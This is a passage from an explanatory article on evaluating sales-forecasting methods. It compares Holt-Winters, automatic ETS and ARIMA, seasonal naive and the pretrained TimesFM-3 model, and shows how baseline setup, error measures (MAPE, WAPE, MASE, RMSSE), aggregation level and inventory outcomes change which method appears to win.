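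The steadiness did not last at longer horizons. In a separate run forecasting 48 months ahead, one set of series had grown and then levelled off near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last month. Its MASE was 8.37, compared with 2.35 for automatic ETS and 1.11 for repeating the last observed value.

The simulated data are cleaner than sales data, with no promotions or empty shelves, and their seasonal patterns are strong. With a short history, automatic ETS did much better on real series than on simulated ones. When Ebrahim and colleagues cut the 1,000 M4 series to their last 24 months, automatic ETS had a MASE of 1.13, compared with 1.05 for TimesFM-3 and 1.31 for seasonal naive. Seasonal naive ignores trend, which is stronger in the M4 series than in the simulated ones. A two-year history is therefore risky for automatic ETS mainly when the seasonal pattern is strong.

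They also tested the methods on 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, mostly after the pretrained models' documented training data ends. Automatic ARIMA scored 0.54, automatic ETS 0.57, TimesFM-3 0.61 and seasonal naive 0.90. The differences among the first three were not statistically significant.

### How a baseline becomes too weak

Recent retail studies don't always include Holt-Winters. Rittikar's Canadian test used ARIMA, SARIMA and two naive forecasts, and Lei and colleagues used ETS on their Walmart data. Karabağ and Fadıloğlu ran Holt-Winters itself, but the relaunch of the beer they studied makes their comparison a poor test of the method.

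Researchers usually weaken a baseline by accident. Chatfield noted that people who propose a method understand it better than its rivals and may get better results from it for that reason alone. Several ordinary mistakes also give the new method an advantage.

A wrong season length is among the most damaging mistakes in setting up a baseline. In a variant of their simulation, Ebrahim and colleagues let the older methods use a 12-month season only if a statistical test detected one, and the test needed at least three years of data. With two years, every series counted as non-seasonal, and seasonal naive became the plain naive forecast. On the drifting seasonal series, the MASE of seasonal naive rose from 1.09 to 4.26. TimesFM-3, at 1.45, then looked like the best method on these series, although it had been well behind seasonal naive with the correct season. The same thing can happen by accident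 when someone loads monthly sales into a program and leaves the season length at its default of 1.

The default settings cause trouble that is harder to see. The near-zero seasonal weight in StatsForecast, Newbold and Granger's limit on α, and the poor starting values in the 1982 competition all made exponential smoothing look worse than it was. A researcher can catch many such faults by checking the fitted weights and plotting a few forecasts. Warning signs include a seasonal weight near zero on a series whose seasonal pattern changes, and a flat forecast for a product that peaks every December.

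A short history leads automatic selection to drop the seasonal component and gives every method less to learn from. Some new methods learn from many products at once, which gives them a real advantage when a firm has mostly new products. But researchers should also test them on longer histories before claiming a general improvement, because a lead measured with 24 months of data may vanish with 48.

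A single method can also be too weak a benchmark. On the 1,000 M4 series, the average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA had a lower error than any of its three members. This average takes little extra effort to compute, so a researcher who claims to beat the best established methods should beat it too. However, it is not a safe replacement for Holt-Winters. On the 24-month series generated by additive Holt-Winters, the average had a MASE of 2.47 because two of its members had errors above 3.

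Seasonal naive is the simplest protection against these problems. It has no weights, starting values or model selection, so little besides the season length can go wrong in setting it up. Suppose a new method had scored 1.50 on the drifting seasonal series with 96 months of history. It would seem to cut the error by 38% compared with the faulty ETS score of 2.41, but its error would be about 50% higher than the 1.01 for seasonal naive.

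Simple baselines can also show that an apparent gain comes from a simple adjustment. In Armstrong and Lusk's collection, McLaughlin examined 15 models on 68 monthly series from the 1982 competition. The naive forecast had a MAPE of 20.0%, and the best model reduced it by 38%. But when he applied the naive forecast to seasonally adjusted data, only six of the 15 models beat it. Most of the models had beaten the plain naive forecast just by accounting for seasonality.

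In *Technology-Enabled Fuel Supply Chain Resilience*, Loutis and Aïmeur (2026) compared nine methods of forecasting weekly fuel demand with the average of the previous year, using the same forecast origins for every method. For national demand in the United States, the methods they selected were not significantly more accurate than that average.

Seasonal naive is too weak to be the only benchmark. Its MASE on the M4 series with full histories was 1.31, against 0.97 for automatic ETS, so a method could beat seasonal naive by 20% and still be worse than automatic ETS.

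## How the choice of measure changes which method wins

Suppose Holt-Winters and a rival method both forecast a shop's monthly sales of two products, and the shop then sells 1,000 units of product A and 10 units of product B.

| | Product A | Product B | MAPE | WAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 1,000 | 10 | | |
| Holt-Winters | 1,020 | 16 | 31% | 2.6% |
| Rival | 1,150 | 12 | 17.5% | 15.0% |

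The rival method has a lower MAPE, but Holt-Winters has a lower WAPE. MAPE's bias towards low forecasts does not explain this difference, because all four forecasts are too high.

Which method wins depends on how much an error on B counts compared with an error on A. Replacing Holt-Winters with the rival adds 130 units of error on A and removes 4 units on B, so the rival is better only if a unit of error on B counts for more than 32.5 units on A. WAPE counts them equally, so Holt-Winters wins. Under MAPE the rival wins, because A sells 100 times as much as B and a unit of error on B therefore counts for 100 units on A.

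Either method could win on MASE, depending on the naive forecast's average error on past sales. If that error was 50 units for A and 3 for B, a one-unit error on B counts as much as an error of about 17 units on A, and Holt-Winters wins with a score of 1.20 against 1.83. If it was 200 units for A and still 3 for B, a one-unit error on B counts as much as about 67 units on A, and the rival wins with 0.71 against 1.05. A shop that measured errors in money would choose the rival if B cost more than 32.5 times as much as A.

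### Rescoring published forecasts

In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy scored the same forecasts from the 1982 M competition with different error measures. They divided 90 annual series into five samples of 18 and ranked 11 methods on each sample. They did the same with 101 quarterly series and 13 methods, including Holt-Winters. They used a rank correlation to measure how well the rankings from different samples agreed. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

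The table gives the average correlation over short and long horizons. For annual forecasts one year ahead, it also gives the number of series each measure would need to be as reliable as the measure in the top row is with 18 series.

| Measure | Average correlation between samples | Series needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts closer than the naive forecast | 0.70 | 18 |
| Median error relative to the naive forecast | 0.58 | 19 |
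| Geometric mean error relative to the naive forecast | 0.53 | 18 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 49 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 | 55 |
| Root mean squared error, in original units | 0.20 | 170 |

On the quarterly series, MAPE was as reliable as the share of forecasts closer to the actual value than the naive forecast, with both at about 0.6. But a reliable measure can still be biased, because one that favours low forecasts in every sample will rank methods consistently from one sample to the next.

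Squared error in original units did badly as a measure because a few series with large values dominate it. A researcher named a Bayesian method the most accurate in the M competition because it had the lowest root mean squared error, but Chatfield later showed that five of the 1,001 series determined that ranking. *Forecasting and loss functions* likewise attributes good results on squared error in that competition to a small number of series. RMSSE avoids this problem by scaling each series first.

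Armstrong and Collopy also compared how the measures ranked forecasting methods. On 18 annual series, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.34, and those from one pair of measures had a correlation of −0.31. On all 90 series, the average rose to 0.68. Much of the disagreement in small studies is therefore due to chance, but some remains with more data.

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues found only small differences between common measures, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage measures. They judged methods by their average rank, which may explain much of the agreement. On a single series, mean absolute error, WAPE, MASE and relative MAE rank the methods in the same order, because each divides the same average error by a number that is the same for every method. If the researchers ranked the methods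 on each series and then averaged the ranks, large and small products would count equally under all these measures. In the opening example, the two methods would then tie on every measure, because each comes first on one product and second on the other.

### A disagreement on real sales

The choice of measure can also matter for ordinary product sales. Davydenko and Fildes used several measures besides average relative MAE to score the household-products manufacturer's forecasts before and after its staff changed them.

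| Measure | Software's forecast | After the staff's changes |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| MAPE without the most extreme 2% | 34.5% | 37.2% |
| Median absolute percentage error | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Average relative MAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A manager who looked at MAPE would tell the staff to stop changing the forecasts. The other three measures suggest that the changes helped.

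The staff raised 3,394 of the forecasts and lowered 1,385. Raising forecasts increased MAPE from 38.9% to 61.5%, although average relative MAE improved slightly, to 0.96. Raising forecasts helped most in months with high sales and hurt most in months with low sales, which MAPE weights most heavily. Lowering forecasts improved both measures, cutting MAPE from 70.5% to 45.1% and average relative MAE to 0.71.

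MAPE is therefore a poor guide to whether the staff should keep raising forecasts. MASE and average relative MAE are better guides if the firm's costs rise in proportion to the error in units.

### Rescoring the TimesFM-3 simulation

In their simulation of TimesFM-3 and the older methods, Ebrahim and colleagues scored the forecasts mainly by MASE but also by MAPE. On the seasonal series whose pattern drifts, seasonal naive had the lowest MAPE, while automatic ARIMA had the lowest MASE at every length from 48 months up. They attribute this difference to MAPE's uneven treatment of high and low forecasts.

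A likelier cause is the way they averaged the results. Their MAPE figures combine all four lengths of history, including the 24-month series on which ARIMA did badly, while the MASE figures are separate for each length. Averaging MASE over the same four lengths gives the same order as MAPE:

| Method | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.03 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.23 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.86% | 1.27 |
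| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 4.54% | 2.00 |
| Automatic ETS | 4.99% | 2.20 |
| Theta | 7.47% | 3.29 |

Which method wins here depends on which series are averaged. Without the 24-month series, ARIMA's average MASE is 0.93 and seasonal naive's is 1.03.

The choice of measure changed the ranking on the series that drift upwards, where the average of the Theta, ETS and ARIMA forecasts came first on MASE and third on MAPE. But the top three methods were within 2% of each other on both measures, too close to say which was best.

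Each of the intermittent series contains a month without sales, so Ebrahim and colleagues could not calculate MAPE for any of them. The MAPE results therefore do not show how the methods perform on this kind of demand.

MASE works on these series, but it favours forecasts of zero, as it did for the slow seller earlier. About 70% of the months have no sales, and forecasting zero every month gave the lowest MASE at every length. The table gives the range of scores over the four lengths.

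| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero every month | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| TimesFM-3, mean | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 |
| Average of past sales | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 |
| Croston's method, corrected | 0.92–1.03 | 0.69–0.76 |

The same TimesFM-3 model has an excellent MASE and a mediocre RMSSE when it reports the median of its predicted distribution. The results reverse when it reports the mean.

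The ranking also changes when we count wins instead of averaging errors. TimesFM-3 had a lower average MASE than the naive forecast on these series, but it was slightly less accurate on 65% to 72% of them. This is probably because the last known month usually has no sales, so the naive forecast is zero throughout, which scores very well on MASE. When the last month does have sales, the naive forecast repeats them for a year and does very badly.

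These results fit the small differences Koutsandreas and colleagues found. Common measures mostly rank methods the same way when there are many series, sales are well above zero and the methods forecast the same statistic. The rankings can differ sharply when products vary greatly in size, when many months have no sales, or when one method forecasts the mean and another the median.

### Totals and single customers

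Changing what is forecast can matter more than changing the measure. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) studied a US marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site work. They forecast the monthly value of completed work up to six months ahead, for the whole marketplace and for 1,887 business customers.

The company's baseline takes the figure for the same month a year earlier and adjusts it for recent growth, which makes it a seasonal naive forecast with drift. It ranked 2nd of 19 methods on the marketplace total, where no method was significantly better, but 23rd of 25 on individual customers, where 19 methods were significantly better. Automatic ETS ranked 14th on individual customers, with an RMSSE of 0.88, compared with 1.09 for the baseline and 0.81 for the best method, a neural network trained on all customers at once.

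The two rankings also used different measures, WAPE for the total and RMSSE for the customers. Islam and Mohammed therefore repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and eight forecast origins. The baseline again ranked 2nd on the total, but 17th on individual customers. Scoring the total by RMSSE instead of WAPE moved the baseline only from 2nd to 1st, and weighting each customer by its spending raised its customer ranking only from 23rd to 20th of 25.

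They then divided all 5,779 customers into groups by size and forecast the total for each group. The table shows the baseline's rank among the 19 methods.

| Number of groups | Customers per group | Rank by median WAPE | Rank by mean RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 |

Changing the measure shifts the baseline's rank by at most three places, while splitting the total into groups lowers it by 12 to 14. Most of that drop happens at the first split, when each group still has more than a thousand customers.

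The total is much steadier than sales to individual customers because their ups and downs cancel out. In a typical month the total moves by 7% of its average level, and the median customer's sales move by 32%. Last year's figure is a good guide to a steady seasonal total, but for a single customer it is mostly random variation.

The ranking on the total is also less certain because it rests on 22 forecast origins and 126 monthly errors, compared with more than 66,000 errors for the customers. A real difference between methods could easily go undetected with so few errors, so finding no method significantly better does not mean the methods were equally good.

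The result also held when Islam and Mohammed ran the same test on monthly Walmart sales from the M5 competition. A similar baseline ranked 1st of 7 on total sales and last on single products in single stores. Ranking by MASE instead of RMSSE changed none of its positions. When they added five pretrained models, the baseline ranked 2nd of 12 on the total and last on single products, where a damped form of simple exponential smoothing was narrowly the best. On Australian tourism data, whose 304 series are already fairly smooth, the baseline again fell from first to last, but only one of the other six methods was significantly better.

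A method that beats Holt-Winters on a firm's total sales may lose to it on individual products, or the reverse. A firm that orders stock by product and store needs to compare the methods at that level.

Islam and Mohammed also scored prediction intervals, using a measure that adds the width of each interval to a penalty when the actual value falls outside it. The rankings by point forecast and by interval had a correlation of only 0.39, and the method with the best point forecasts came 11th on intervals. On the Walmart data the correlation was 0.89, so the weak correlation may be specific to the marketplace. Firms that use intervals to set spare stock still have reason to score the intervals separately.

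### Accuracy and filled orders

The most accurate sales forecast doesn't always lead to the best decision. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, tested 38 methods on spare parts for a logistics company. The company's customers often order several parts at once, and an order counts as filled only if every part is available. On average, 70% of the monthly demand figures were zero.

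One study converted each method's forecasts into stock levels with the same rule, which covers expected demand over seven months (six for delivery and one between reviews) and adds spare stock for uncertainty. The study then replayed 20,330 real orders. The methods' ranks on accuracy and on filled orders had a correlation of −0.555, so the more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders.

| Method | Accuracy rank (MASE) | Orders filled | Stock, relative to the naive forecast |
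|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 56% | 0.96 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 11 | 63% | 1.00 |
| Croston's method | 35 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA, which forecasts over longer periods and then splits the result | 37 | 91% | 1.49 |

The accurate methods mostly forecast too low. Low forecasts score well when parts rarely sell, but they leave the company out of stock when an order arrives. Croston's method and ADIDA forecast too high, which leaves the company with extra stock.

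The same trade-off appeared within one method when Chin and colleagues multiplied TimesFM's forecasts for a sample of 500 parts by a constant. Of the constants they tried, 0.75 gave the lowest MASE, although the unscaled forecasts were already too low. It also reduced the share of demand periods that the company could serve in full from 64% to 59%. Multiplying by about 1.39 removed the bias and raised that share to 68%, but required 76% more stock.

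Croston's method needs about 50% more stock than the weighted moving average, so the table doesn't show that it is the better choice. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the amount of spare stock that minimised its costs, the correlation weakened to −0.278 and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the spare stock's effect seems to come from the common rule, though the methods that forecast low filled at most 63% of orders even with the largest safety margin tested.

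The relationship between accuracy and customer service also depends on the data. On a sample of M5 products, which sell more regularly than spare parts, more accurate methods tended to serve customers better, with a correlation of +0.359. The spare-parts data had little seasonality, so the study provides no direct evidence about Holt-Winters. Its main lesson is that firms should check the stock a forecast leads to before choosing it for its accuracy.

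### Running a fair comparison with Holt-Winters

The researcher should choose a measure that suits the decision before seeing any results. A firm that adds up product forecasts to plan purchases needs expected sales, so RMSSE is suitable. If every unit of error costs about the same in either direction, mean absolute error relative to Holt-Winters is better. A firm that sets stock levels needs more than a single forecast. For example, if an unsold unit costs $1 and a lost sale costs $4, the firm should hold enough stock to cover demand 80% of the time, because 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. It can then compare the methods by replaying past sales and adding up the costs of each.

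Both methods should forecast the same statistic. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every method by absolute error but fit only the new method that way, while its competitors minimise squared error. A researcher who scores by absolute error can fit Holt-Winters by absolute error too, or at least also report a squared-error score. *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that there is little evidence that fitting and scoring by the same measure affects comparisons. That argument was about competitions such as the M competition, and the TimesFM-3 results show that it does not hold for intermittent demand.

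Armstrong advises against choosing a method by how well it fits the data used to estimate it. A rolling origin gives a better test, and Islam and Mohammed's design is a reasonable one to follow. They made forecasts from eight origins, three months apart, each reaching six months ahead. At every origin they used only earlier data to retrain the neural networks and other models that learn from many customers. The Holt-Winters weights and starting values should also be estimated again at each origin. The method should have the correct season length and at least two full years of history.

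The forecasts should be at the level where the firm makes its decisions. If it decides at several levels, the researcher should report the results for each level separately, since an average can hide that different methods win at different levels.

Results by type of series are also more useful than one overall score. Islam and Mohammed sorted customers by how often they bought and how much the amounts varied. Customers who bought at least once every 1.32 months on average counted as regular, and amounts counted as variable if their squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the squared mean) was above 0.49. Across the four groups, three different methods ranked first. They sorted the customers again at every forecast origin, using only earlier data. For a test of Holt-Winters, it makes sense to also separate seasonal from non-seasonal products and short histories from long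 ones.

Researchers should report a measure of bias with every accuracy score. In the opening example, the Holt-Winters forecasts were 2.6% too high in total and the rival's were 15% too high, but MAPE doesn't show this difference. If a new method wins on MAPE and its forecasts are low, researchers should also compare it with the scaled-down Holt-Winters forecasts described earlier.

When there are many series, the size of a difference matters more than its statistical significance, because with 66,000 errors almost any gap is significant. Researchers should also check their arithmetic, because a mistake can change which method wins. Islam and Mohammed at first found that their company's rule for choosing methods was worse than always using the baseline, but they had divided the rule's errors by a smaller number than they used for the other methods. After the correction, the rule was 23.5%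 better than the baseline.

The researcher should report how many series and periods the scores leave out, and why. In Davydenko and Fildes's data, 271 of 6,882 months (4%) had no sales, so MAPE could not include them. Islam and Mohammed scored only 1,887 of 5,779 customers, mainly because the others had too little history. When a method fails on some series, Chin and colleagues count the failures and never substitute a baseline's forecast without saying so. If two methods cover different series, then to be fair the researcher should compare them only on the series that both can forecast, and report how many each one missed.
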